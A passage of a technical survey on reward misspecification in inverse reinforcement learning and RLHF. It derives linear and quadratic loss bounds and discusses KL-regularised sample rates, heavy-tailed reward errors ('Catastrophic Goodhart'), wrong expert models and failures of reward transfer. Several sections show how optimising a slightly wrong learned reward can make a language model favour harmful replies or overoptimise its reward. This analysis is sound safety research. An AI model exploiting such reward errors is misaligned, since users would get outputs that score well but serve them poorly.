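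Dividing by $H$ gives a loss of $2\varepsilon$ per step. This has the same form as the sup-norm reward bound, but $\varepsilon$ here is an error in a sum of rewards. A reward error of $\delta$ at every step can shift $Q^\star$ by $H\delta$, so the bound through the value function becomes $2H^2\delta$ in total reward, whereas planning directly with the learned reward loses at most $2H\delta$.

*Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) assumes only that some weighted sum of $d$ features, with at most $k$ non-zero weights at each step, is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^\star$. Fitting the last step first and working backwards fails badly in this setting. Du, Yang and Wang prove that estimating the value of every action to within less than $2\varepsilon$ can require trying nearly all of them. An estimate that tries far fewer may therefore double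 the error at each step, and after ten steps the error could be about a thousand times as large.

Their algorithm instead keeps a separate list of candidate weights for each step. It collects data with the most optimistic candidates and discards those whose predictions disagree with the observed reward plus the predicted value of the next state. With enough data and a fine enough grid of candidates, its loss approaches $2\varepsilon H$. It needs a number of samples that is polynomial in $d$ and $H$ for fixed $k$ but grows as $d^k$. An earlier elimination method by Jiang and colleagues would guarantee only a loss of order $H\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ in this setting.

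A learner that takes no samples cannot avoid the factor $H$. In the example by Du and colleagues, one of two actions at each step, chosen at random, earns $\varepsilon$ and the other earns nothing. The same function approximates $Q^\star$ to within $\varepsilon$ whichever actions earn the reward, so knowing it doesn't help the learner find them. The learner can only guess, and loses about $H\varepsilon/2$ on average.

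Samples reduce the loss only a little. Du and colleagues group the steps into blocks of length $T$ and hide one reward of $\varepsilon$ at the end of each block. To find it, a learner must search a number of paths that is exponential in $T$, so with a polynomial number of samples the loss is still of order $H\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. Du and colleagues also report that Amortila and colleagues independently reached the rate $H\varepsilon$ in 2024 without sparsity, assuming that a single data distribution can cover what all policies visit.

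## The quadratic view: judged by the regularised objective, the loss is second-order

In the one-state problem with true rewards 0.2 apart, a learner that estimates the difference as 0.18 loses 0.0045 in true value, not counting the entropy bonus. The learner's choices are more random than the expert's, so its bonus is larger, by 0.0043 at $\tau=0.1$. Its loss on the regularised objective, still with the true reward, is therefore only 0.00023. An estimate of 0.198 has a tenth of the error. The loss in true value also falls to about a tenth, but the regularised loss falls to 0.0000021, about a hundredth of its earlier value.

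The expert's policy maximises the regularised objective, which is reward plus bonus. Near that maximum, the changes in reward and bonus from a small change of policy nearly cancel, so the loss is second-order in the policy change. A reward error of size $\varepsilon$ moves the policy by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, so the regularised loss is of order $\varepsilon^2$.

### The derivation for one step

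Write $F_r(p)=\langle r,p\rangle-h(p)$ for the regularised objective in a single state, where $h$ is $\eta$-strongly convex in the 1-norm. Let $p^\star$ maximise it for the true reward and $\hat p$ for a learned reward that is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on every action. The regularised gap is

$$F_{r^\star}(p^\star)-F_{r^\star}(\hat p)=\langle r^\star-\hat r,\;p^\star-\hat p\rangle-\big[F_{\hat r}(\hat p)-F_{\hat r}(p^\star)\big].$$

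With $d=\|p^\star-\hat p\|_1$, the first term on the right is at most $\varepsilon d$. The bracket is the shortfall of $p^\star$ under the learned reward, and strong convexity makes it at least $\eta d^2/2$, as in the square-root bound. Hence

$$F_{r^\star}(p^\star)-F_{r^\star}(\hat p)\ \le\ \varepsilon d-\frac{\eta}{2}d^2\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\eta}.$$

Dropping the bracket recovers the linear bound, because $d$ is at most 2. The quadratic bound is smaller when $\varepsilon$ is below $4\eta$. For $\eta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the quadratic bound is 0.0005 and the linear bound is 0.02.

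The regularised gap can come close to the quadratic bound when two actions are equally good. For example, if the learned rewards are 0.51 and 0.49 and the true rewards are both 0.5, then $\varepsilon=0.01$, and at $\tau=0.1$ the gap is 0.000498.

The same cancellation appears in the derivative of the optimal regularised value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in their 2026 paper that adding a small multiple of a function $g$ to the reward changes this value at a rate equal to the unregularised value of $g$ under the current optimal policy. The resulting change in the policy has no first-order effect. The regularised gap is therefore the height of the optimal-value function at $r^\star$ above its tangent at $\hat r$, which is a Bregman divergence between rewards instead of policies.

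### Many steps

The derivation carries over to a whole decision process if occupancy measures take the place of action probabilities. For entropy, the bracket becomes $\tau(1-\gamma)$ times the KL divergence between randomly stopped trajectories. The last state and action of such a trajectory follow the occupancy measure, so Pinsker's inequality makes the bracket at least $\frac{\tau(1-\gamma)}{2}$ times the squared 1-norm distance between the two occupancy measures. If $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $r^\star$ everywhere, this gives

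$$\max_\pi J_\tau(r^\star,\pi)-J_\tau(r^\star,\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\tau(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\tau=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 0.005. For other strongly convex penalties, the bound has a larger horizon factor. A reward error of $\varepsilon$ can shift long-run values by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and applying the one-step bound to those values in each state gives $\varepsilon^2/(2\eta(1-\gamma)^2)$.

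This also changes the comparison between the square-root and linear bounds. If the expert is optimal for $r^\star$ with the entropy bonus, one can exchange the two rewards in the argument, which shows that the value realizability error is itself second-order:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{val}}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon_\infty^2}{2\tau(1-\gamma)}.$$

The earlier comparison used only $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}\le2\varepsilon_\infty$. Substituting the sharper estimate into the entropy version of the square-root bound gives a gap in true value of at most

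$$\frac{R\,\varepsilon_\infty}{2\tau(1-\gamma)}.$$

The square root cancels the square, so for such an expert the square-root bound is linear in the reward error, though its constant is still large. For $R=1$, $\tau=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward error of 0.001, the bound is 0.05, compared with 0.32 from the cruder substitution and 0.002 from the direct bound for an unregularised learner.

### Lemma 3.6: bounds from both sides

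Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) bound the regularised gap from below as well as from above. Their Lemma 3.6 measures the distance between two rewards after removing differences that have no effect on behaviour:

$$\operatorname{dist}(r,r')=\min_{\psi}\ \|r-r'+u_\psi\|_2,\qquad u_\psi(s,a)=\psi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\psi(s')\mid s,a].$$

The functions $u_\psi$ are the potential-shaping terms, one for each function $\psi$ of the state. Under any policy, the expected discounted sum of $u_\psi$ telescopes to the expected value of $\psi(s_0)$ at the starting state, so adding $u_\psi$ to a reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount. If $\pi_r$ is the regularised optimum for $r$, the lemma reads

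$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\operatorname{dist}(r,r')^2\ \le\ \max_\pi J_h(r',\pi)-J_h(r',\pi_r)\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\bar\eta}\operatorname{dist}(r,r')^2 .$$

Here $\bar\eta$ is the strong convexity constant of the penalty as a function of the occupancy measure, in the Euclidean norm, and $\sigma$ is a positive constant that depends on the problem and the set of rewards.

In the workshop, removing shaping terms cuts the bound on the regularised gap to a quarter. The speed-only reward with $w=0.5$ undervalues fast running by 0.5 on a new machine and overvalues it by 0.5 on a worn one. Since speed does not affect wear, any function of the state is a shaping term. Adding 0.25 to the learned reward on new machines and subtracting 0.25 on worn ones leaves an error of size 0.25 everywhere. The one-step bound in each state is then $0.25^2/(2\times0.5)=0.0625$, down from 0.25. The actual regularised gap is 0.054.

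The lower bound requires removing these terms. The rewards $r^\star$ and $r^\star+0.3$ lead to the same policy, so the gap is zero and any positive lower bound would be false.

Both bounds are stated under the same assumptions:

- The slope of the penalty becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero, as it does for entropy.
- Every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.
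- The penalty is strongly convex over occupancy measures.
- Its gradient changes at a bounded rate away from the boundary.

The infinite slope keeps optimal policies away from the boundary, so only shaping terms can change a reward without changing its optimal policy. Without the infinite slope, two rewards that differ by more than shaping terms can both make the same action certain, and observing the expert does not distinguish them. Even then, the linear bound holds: Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for an arbitrary regulariser or none, the gap is at most twice the sup-norm distance after shaping.

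The constant $\sigma$ cannot be the same for all rewards. At $\tau=0.1$, if two actions have equal learned rewards but true rewards 0.2 apart, the regularised gap is 0.043. If the learned rewards are instead 1.0 apart and the true rewards 1.2 apart, the reward error is the same, but the gap is only 0.000005 because both policies play the better action more than 99.99% of the time. Restricting the rewards to a bounded set keeps $\sigma$ above zero, though for entropy regularisation the paper's lower bound on $\sigma$ is exponentially small in the effective horizon.

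The upper bound holds for any pair of rewards, whether or not they belong to the class. The lower bound holds for pairs within the chosen set, so if the class is misspecified, that set has to be large enough to include the true reward.

### How the square root disappears

Inverse reinforcement learning supplies a value error, not a reward error. Suppose the expert is optimal for $r^\star$ on the regularised objective and falls short by $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$ under the learned reward. The lower bound of the lemma turns this into a reward distance,

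$$\operatorname{dist}(r^\star,\hat r)\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon_{\text{val}}}{\sigma}},$$

and the upper bound squares that distance:

$$\max_\pi J_h(r^\star,\pi)-J_h(r^\star,\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\bar\eta}\cdot\frac{2\varepsilon_{\text{val}}}{\sigma}=\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{val}}}{\bar\eta\,\sigma}.$$

The final gap is linear in the value error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use these two steps, with a geometric factor between them, to bound the loss when a reward learned from two experts is reused under new dynamics.

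With entropy as the regulariser, we can see the result more directly. The value realizability error is a multiple of the KL divergence from the expert to the learner, and the regularised gap under the true reward is the same multiple of the KL divergence from the learner to the expert. In the workshop, the error is 0.015 and the gap is 0.019. In the one-state problem, they are 0.00022 and 0.00023.

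The two directions differ substantially only if the learner does things that the expert almost never does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) cite a lemma by Birgé and Massart that limits the difference. If no trajectory is more than $B$ times as likely under the learner as under the expert, the lemma implies that the regularised gap is at most $(2+\log B)\,\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$. The constant $2+\log B$ grows only logarithmically with $B$, so it can be far smaller than $1/(\bar\eta\sigma)$.

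All of this assumes that the expert is optimal for the true reward. The first one-state example of the square-root section violates that assumption, because its expert splits 0.6 to 0.4 between two actions. There the learner falls 0.098 short of the expert on the regularised objective, almost as much as in true value. The expert does not maximise this objective, so the first-order change in the objective does not vanish and the square-root dependence remains.

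### Fast rates from data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on a reward learned from people's ratings or comparisons of its responses. It usually replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty of $\tau$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, such as the model before this training. If the reference policy is uniform, subtracting this penalty is the same as adding the entropy bonus, up to a constant. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, study the one-step version, in which the state is a prompt and the action is a response. They use the inverse temperature $\eta = 1/\tau$, but the bounds below are written in terms of $\tau$.

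With $n$ ratings, the squared error of a fitted reward is typically of order $1/n$. Earlier analyses took its root and obtained a loss of order $1/\sqrt n$, so that reaching a gap of $\alpha$ required on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ ratings. Zhao and colleagues instead show that the regularised gap is at most

$$\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat r-r^\star)^2\big],$$

where the average is over the responses of a policy that is optimal for some reward between the true and the learned one. About $1/(\tau\alpha)$ ratings are then enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a gap of 0.001 at $\tau=0.1$ takes 10,000 ratings instead of a million.

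The data must cover that in-between policy, which nobody knows in advance. The algorithm therefore collects data in two stages. It first collects responses from the reference policy, fits a reward and computes the optimal policy for that reward. It then collects the remaining responses from this new policy and refits the reward to all the data. The first stage needs on the order of $D^2/\tau^2$ ratings, where $D^2$ measures how much two candidate rewards can disagree on a single response, relative to their average squared disagreement under the reference policy. After that, the learned reward is within about $\tau$ of the true one everywhere, and the in-between policy's probability for each response is at most a constant times the second-stage policy's. Coverage therefore adds to the number of ratings instead of multiplying it. Pairwise comparisons give the same rates, with an extra factor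 exponential in the range of the rewards.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for small $\tau$ and $\alpha$, any algorithm needs a number of samples of order at least

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\tau\alpha},\ \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\Big\}$$

on some problem, times the logarithm of the size of the reward class. The fast rate is thus available only when the target gap is below the temperature.

Their theorems assume that the class contains the true reward, so they have no misfit term. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption. In the one-step problem their misfit $\zeta$ is exactly the sup-norm reward error $\varepsilon_\infty$. Over $T$ rounds, the regularised gaps add up to at most a constant times

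$$\frac1\tau\Big[d_{\mathcal R}\log(NT/\delta)+T\zeta^2\Big]$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $N$ is the number of rewards in the class and $d_{\mathcal R}$ is a measure of its complexity. In each round the misfit therefore contributes a loss of order $\zeta^2/\tau$, which is 0.001 for $\zeta=0.01$ and $\tau=0.1$, up to a constant.

The algorithm fits a reward by least squares, then adds an uncertainty bonus and $\zeta$. With high probability, this optimistic reward is at least as high as the true one everywhere. The average in the quadratic bound can then be over the learner's own policy, which also collects the data, so the guarantee needs no separate coverage assumption. The algorithm requires $\zeta$ or an upper bound on it as input. When $\zeta$ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with a range of candidate values and selecting among them.

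For problems with $H$ steps, Hong and colleagues measure misfit against the long-run targets that the algorithm fits at each step, which are the immediate reward plus the regularised value of the next state. For each target, some function in the class must be within $\zeta$ of it at every state and action. The misfit contributes a loss of order $H^3\zeta^2/\tau$ per episode, up to logarithmic factors. Errors from up to $H$ later steps can add up in a long-run value, and squaring the sum gives $H^2$. The remaining factor of $H$ comes from adding the losses over $H$ steps. They have no matching lower bound and leave open whether this dependence on $H$ can be improved.

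In inverse reinforcement learning, the misfit enters the 2026 result of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour differently. Write $P_E$, $P_r$ and $\hat P_n$ for the trajectory distributions of the expert, of the optimal policy for $r$, and of the policy learned from $n$ demonstrations. For linear reward classes, with high probability,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,\hat P_n)\ \le\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_r)+\mathcal O(1/n).$$

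If we multiply both sides by the temperature, the left-hand side becomes the expert's shortfall under the learned reward and the minimum becomes the value realizability error, with a coefficient of exactly one. The $1/n$ term is also second-order. Sampling noise shifts the expert's average feature totals by about $1/\sqrt n$ and the learned weights by a similar amount, but the loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only by about $1/n$. The proof requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction at the best weights.

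This inequality alone does not bound the learner's loss under the true reward. If the class contains that reward and the expert is optimal for it, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, once $n$ is large enough, the KL divergences in the two directions agree up to a constant. The regularised gap then also falls as $1/n$. If the class does not contain the true reward, one also needs a bound on the ratio $B$.

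| Result | Measure of misfit | Contribution to the bound | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Lemma 3.6 | Reward distance after shaping | $\operatorname{dist}^2/(2\bar\eta)$ | Regularised gap, true reward |
| Zhao and colleagues | Assumed to be zero | None | Regularised gap, true reward |
| Hong and colleagues, one step | Sup-norm reward error $\zeta$ | Order $\zeta^2/\tau$ per round | Regularised gap, true reward |
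| Hong and colleagues, $H$ steps | Sup-norm error $\zeta$ in long-run targets | Order $H^3\zeta^2/\tau$ per episode | Regularised gap, true reward |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026 | Value realizability error | $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$, factor one | Expert's shortfall, learned reward |

The last row is linear in $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$, while the other rows with a misfit term are quadratic in it. These results are consistent because $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$ is already of the order of a squared reward error when the expert is optimal for the true reward.

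### Converting back to the true reward

Suppose the user cares only about reward, and entropy was just a training aid. Let $L=\log|\mathcal A|$, the largest possible entropy in a state. The best regularised value is at least the best plain value, since entropy is never negative, and the learner's plain value is at most $\tau L$ below its regularised value. In the one-step problem the gap in true reward to the unregularised optimum is therefore at most

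$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\tau}+\tau L .$$

A low temperature makes the first term large, and a high temperature the second. The best choice is $\tau=\varepsilon/\sqrt{2L}$, which makes the two terms equal and gives a total of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2L}.$$

The converted bound is again linear in $\varepsilon$. For two actions it is $1.18\,\varepsilon$, below the classical $2\varepsilon$, because a learner that randomises between two nearly tied actions cannot pick the wrong one every time. In the example that attained the classical bound, this learner loses 0.05 instead of 0.1. With eight or more actions, the classical bound is smaller, and for 1,000 actions the converted bound is $3.7\,\varepsilon$. In longer problems the same calculation gives $\varepsilon\sqrt{2L/(1-\gamma)}$.

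If the penalty is a KL divergence from a reference policy, $L$ becomes $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the best response under the reference policy. For $p = 10^{-6}$, the converted bound is $5.3\,\varepsilon$.

The fast sampling rate of $1/(\tau\alpha)$ disappears in the same way. A true gap of $\alpha$ requires a temperature $\tau$ of order $\alpha/L$ to keep the bias small, and the rate then becomes $L/\alpha^2$.

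The quadratic rate therefore holds for a user who values the regularised objective itself, such as someone who would give up some reward for more varied text, provided they trade one for the other at the rate set by the training temperature. In the one-state problem, if the user gives entropy a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the learner falls 0.0024 short of the expert when the estimated difference is 0.18, and 0.00021 short when it is 0.198. This loss is linear in the error because the change in the entropy bonus cancels only half the change in reward. Zhao and colleagues, however, motivate the KL penalty as protection against overfitting to the learned reward. A user who adopts the penalty for that reason still cares about the true reward, so their loss is first-order in the reward error.

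## The sceptical view: a small error need not mean a small loss

Each bound so far guarantees a small loss when the error is small, but only for a particular measure of error and a particular use of the reward. A developer may check a learned reward in another way, such as by its average error on test data, or reuse it in a new setting. A reward that looks accurate can then still produce a bad policy. This can happen if the data leave out situations the optimised policy will visit, rare errors are very large, the learning method uses a wrong model of the expert's behaviour, or the environment changes.

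### Errors that the training data hardly contain

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and measure a learned reward by its average absolute error on the data, $\mathbb E_\rho|\hat r-r^\star|$. Take any policy $\pi_{\text{bad}}$, however poor, and let $B$ be the set of state-action pairs it can visit. Now set $\hat r=1$ on $B$ and $\hat r=r^\star$ everywhere else. Under this reward $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ earns the maximum at every step, so no policy beats it. The average error is

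$$\sum_{(s,a)\in B}\rho(s,a)\,\big(1-r^\star(s,a)\big)\ \le\ \rho(B).$$

If the state-action pairs of a bad policy have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$ in the data, some reward with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ makes that policy optimal. This is consistent with the coverage argument, because the coverage coefficient of $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ is at least $1/\rho(B)$.

Collecting the data differently does not always help. Suppose a chatbot could answer a prompt with any of a million harmful replies. Under any data distribution, at least one of those replies has a probability of at most one in a million. A learned reward can therefore give that reply the top score with an average error of just 0.000001.

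In a small problem, good coverage is enough to ensure that a small average error means a small loss. If every state-action pair has weight at least $p$ in the data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ means an error of at most $\varepsilon/p$ everywhere, and the linear bound limits the gap to $2\varepsilon/p$. But with a million possible replies, $1/p$ is at least a million, so the bound can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small.

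Regularisation can restore a bound without covering everything equally. Suppose the data come from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the learner pays a penalty of $\tau$ times the KL divergence from it. In a one-step problem the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\tau}$. If both rewards lie between 0 and $R$, neither the learned policy nor the regularised optimum for the true reward can make an action more than $e^{R/\tau}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Their coverage coefficients are therefore at most $e^{R/\tau}$, and the coverage argument gives

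$$\text{regularised gap}\ \le\ 2\,e^{R/(2\tau)}\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}.$$

For $R=1$ and a squared error of 0.0001, the bound is 0.054 at $\tau=0.5$ but 2.97 at $\tau=0.1$, which is too large to be useful. The squared error has to be small compared with $e^{-R/\tau}$, so the learned reward must be extremely accurate when the temperature is low.

A two-reply example shows the same sensitivity to temperature. The reference policy gives a safe reply with probability 0.99 and a harmful one with probability 0.01. Their true rewards are 0.5 and 0. The learned reward is correct for the safe reply but is 1 for the harmful one, so the average error is 0.01. An unregularised learner always gives the harmful reply. With the penalty, the learner gives it 60% of the time at $\tau=0.1$ and 2.7% of the time at $\tau=0.5$. The limit on probability ratios also applies to good replies. At $\tau=0.5$, no reply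 can become more than 7.4 times as likely as under the reference policy, even if it is far better than the usual one.

The error in the square-root bound accounts for this construction. It compares the expert with the *best* policy for the learned reward, so it increases when the learned reward overrates a reply that the expert avoids. In the two-reply example at $\tau=0.1$, with the reference policy as the expert, the error is 0.086 and the square-root bound is 0.65, which is above the actual loss of 0.295 in true reward. But the learner has to find that best policy to compute the error. If its optimiser misses the harmful reply during reward learning, and a stronger optimiser finds it later, the computed error was too low.

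### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL bound above depends on bounded rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what can happen without them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. A random variable is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential, so that

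$$e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)\to\infty\qquad\text{for every }t>0.$$

Their first theorem concerns any heavy-tailed distribution $Q$ with a finite mean. For every target $M$ and every $\epsilon>0$, there is a distribution with a mean above $M$ whose KL divergence from $Q$ is below $\epsilon$. To construct it, choose a high threshold $t$ and increase the probability of exceeding $t$ to $c/t$, keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The mean rises by about $c$ or more, since a mass of $c/t$ moves to values above $t$. The KL divergence is roughly

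$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X>t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose, for example, that the reward exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$, and let $c=10$. With a threshold of 1,000, the reward exceeds the threshold 1% of the time under the new distribution. The mean rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is 0.15. With a threshold of 100,000, the mean still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0024. If the tail were $e^{-x}$ instead, raising the mean by 10 in this way would require a divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

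Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where each action appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. They also prove that the mean of a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when the KL divergence is small. So if utility is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and almost no divergence from the base model, but are no more useful than that model. Selecting outputs whose learned reward $U$ exceeds a high threshold, with no KL penalty, has a similar result if the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail.

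This failure cannot occur if the learned reward is bounded. If the error lies in an interval of length $b$, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its mean at KL divergence $d$ to $b\sqrt{d/2}$. With $b=1$ and $d=0.0024$, the change is at most 0.035, instead of 15. The regularised problem also needs a condition like this to have a solution. Its optimal value is $\tau\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{U/\tau}]$, which is infinite at every temperature if $U$ is heavy-tailed. The expert's shortfall is then also infinite, and the square-root bound is uninformative. Renard and colleagues avoid this by bounding both the weights and the features.

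If the *true* reward has range $R$, the same inequality implies that the true value of a policy at divergence $d$ is within $R\sqrt{d/2}$ of the base model's. The low-divergence policies in the theorem therefore gain little from training, but they are not much worse than the base model. A policy with a larger divergence can be much worse.

A model with a finite context window has finitely many inputs, so its reward is bounded and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call such a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores on text from a chat model. The larger model's scores on random tokens were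 ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring sequences found none extreme enough to matter. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

They also say that the low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. Training with a fixed penalty weight would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and utility might rise too. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence at a target. In their toy model, a policy can raise the reward further at the same divergence by making its errors more extreme, but it must either make them rarer or let the quality of its answers fall. Once the reward is large, letting quality fall raises the reward much more than making the errors rarer.

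The tests make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed in 2023, when true performance fell as training pushed a learned reward higher. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that error and utility are dependent. They prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded utility, utility grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero. This can fail when the error depends on utility, even if the error averages zero at every level of utility. In their counterexample, utility is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 when utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from errors on mediocre outputs, so selecting for them cannot push average utility above about 1.

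Clipping the learned reward is therefore a sensible precaution, but it can itself misspecify the reward. Financial returns, for instance, are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping threshold, however large the loss.

### A wrong model of the expert

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner has to assume how the expert turns rewards into actions. Some mistakes in that assumption do little harm. If the reward class is wide enough, a wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward. In a one-step problem, the learner also identifies the best action as long as the expert chooses it most often.

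The rest of the reward may still be wrong. Suppose three actions have true rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, and an expert chooses the first 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A learner that assumes entropy regularisation with $\tau=0.1$ infers that the first action is better than each of the others by 0.29. If the first action later becomes unavailable, the learned reward ranks the other two equally, although their true rewards are 0.9 and 0.

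A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose a person can take a small prize now or a large one tomorrow, with true rewards 1 and 1.5. The person discounts by 0.5 per day, so the large prize is worth 0.75 today. The learner is given the small prize's reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, so it infers a reward of $0.75/0.9\approx0.83$ for the large prize. This fits the person's choices perfectly, and a policy trained on this reward in the same situation chooses as the person does. If both prizes are later available on the same day, an unregularised learner takes the small one and loses 0.5 in true reward.

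Potential shaping extends this example to almost any environment. Let the expert discount by $\gamma_E$ and the learner by $\gamma_L$, and consider the reward

$$\psi(s)-\gamma_E\,\mathbb E[\psi(s')]=\big(\psi(s)-\gamma_L\,\mathbb E[\psi(s')]\big)+(\gamma_L-\gamma_E)\,\mathbb E[\psi(s')].$$

For the expert this is pure shaping, so an entropy-regularised expert acts uniformly at random. Reversing the sign of $\psi$ does not change this behaviour. For someone who discounts by $\gamma_L$, only the bracket is shaping, and the remaining last term ranks policies in opposite orders for $\psi$ and $-\psi$. The expert's behaviour is the same in both cases, so no reward inferred from it can rank the policies correctly in both. The argument holds however close the two discount factors are, provided that actions affect the next state. Shaping also depends on the transition probabilities, so a wrong model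 of the environment causes the same problem.

A wrong ranking does not always mean a large loss, though. If the true reward is at most $R$ in size, $\psi$ is at most $R/(1-\gamma_E)$, and the remaining term is at most

$$\frac{|\gamma_L-\gamma_E|\,R}{1-\gamma_E}.$$

For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91 this is $0.1R$. If a measure rescales rewards before comparing them, the measured error can be large for any mismatch, but in this construction the loss shrinks as the mismatch shrinks.

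Even a learner with the right model of the expert can find a reward that is unsafe to optimise. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) note that infinitely many rewards can explain the same expert, however many demonstrations the learner has. Earlier theory therefore tried to recover the whole feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert optimal. They prove that learning this set efficiently is impossible in general when there are very many states, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They instead classify individual rewards by compatibility, which measures how close the expert's performance under a reward comes to the best possible performance under it. The shortfall is the unregularised counterpart of the value realizability error. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, their algorithm needs on the order of $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$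 samples to learn the transitions well enough for accuracy $\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. The rate is the same for optimal and suboptimal experts.

Perfect compatibility does not make a reward safe, however accurately it is measured. Suppose a driver always takes the road to the station, although a path through a park is just as fast. This behaviour is perfectly compatible with a reward for arriving on time, and also with one that adds a penalty for driving through the park. Under the first reward, a policy that drives through the park is also optimal. If the expert may be suboptimal by up to some known amount, as Lazzati and colleagues also allow, even more rewards are compatible, including some under which the park route is slightly better.

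An entropy bonus helps here, as it does with constant rewards. At $\tau=0.1$ the driver's shortfall under the first reward is $0.1\log2\approx0.069$ instead of zero, so a reward that penalises the park scores better in the inference game. But the bonus protects the user only where the learner has seen the expert choose.

### A good fit in one environment, a bad policy in another

One reason to learn a reward instead of copying actions is to reuse it when the environment changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example that shows how this reuse can fail badly. The example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the temperature is 1, and the process is equally likely to start in either state.

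The learner observes experts in two environments. In the first, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount $\beta$. Suppose the learner recovers a reward of −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, the exact opposite of the true reward.

In the first environment actions have no consequences, so the expert acts uniformly at random under either reward, and the error is zero. In the second, the expert's choices depend on the reward only through $\beta$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error by a multiple of $\beta$. The actual error is even smaller, because the policy changes by order $\beta$ and the regularised loss is second-order in that change. For small $\beta$ the error is about $0.11\beta^2$ in normalised value, or 0.000011 for $\beta=0.01$.

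Then the environment changes. In state 0 one action now stays there and the other leads to state 1, which has no exit. A policy trained on the learned reward stays in state 0 about 96% of the time at each step, while the true reward is all in state 1. Its regularised loss is 4.81 in return, or 0.481 in normalised value. (The formula printed in the paper puts the choice in state 1 instead, which would give a loss of about 1.1. The figure of 4.81 belongs to the environment described here.)

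Earlier work by Cao and colleagues and by Rolland and colleagues showed that two experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant if their environments share no shaping terms other than constants. The example meets this condition for every positive $\beta$. The condition is enough if the learner knows both policies exactly, but here a tiny error in them can leave the learner unable to distinguish the reward from its complete reversal.

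Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. For each environment, the shaping terms form a linear subspace of the space of rewards. Two such subspaces can be compared by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace. Constant rewards belong to every shaping subspace, so the first angle is always zero. The second, $\theta_2$, measures how different the two environments are.

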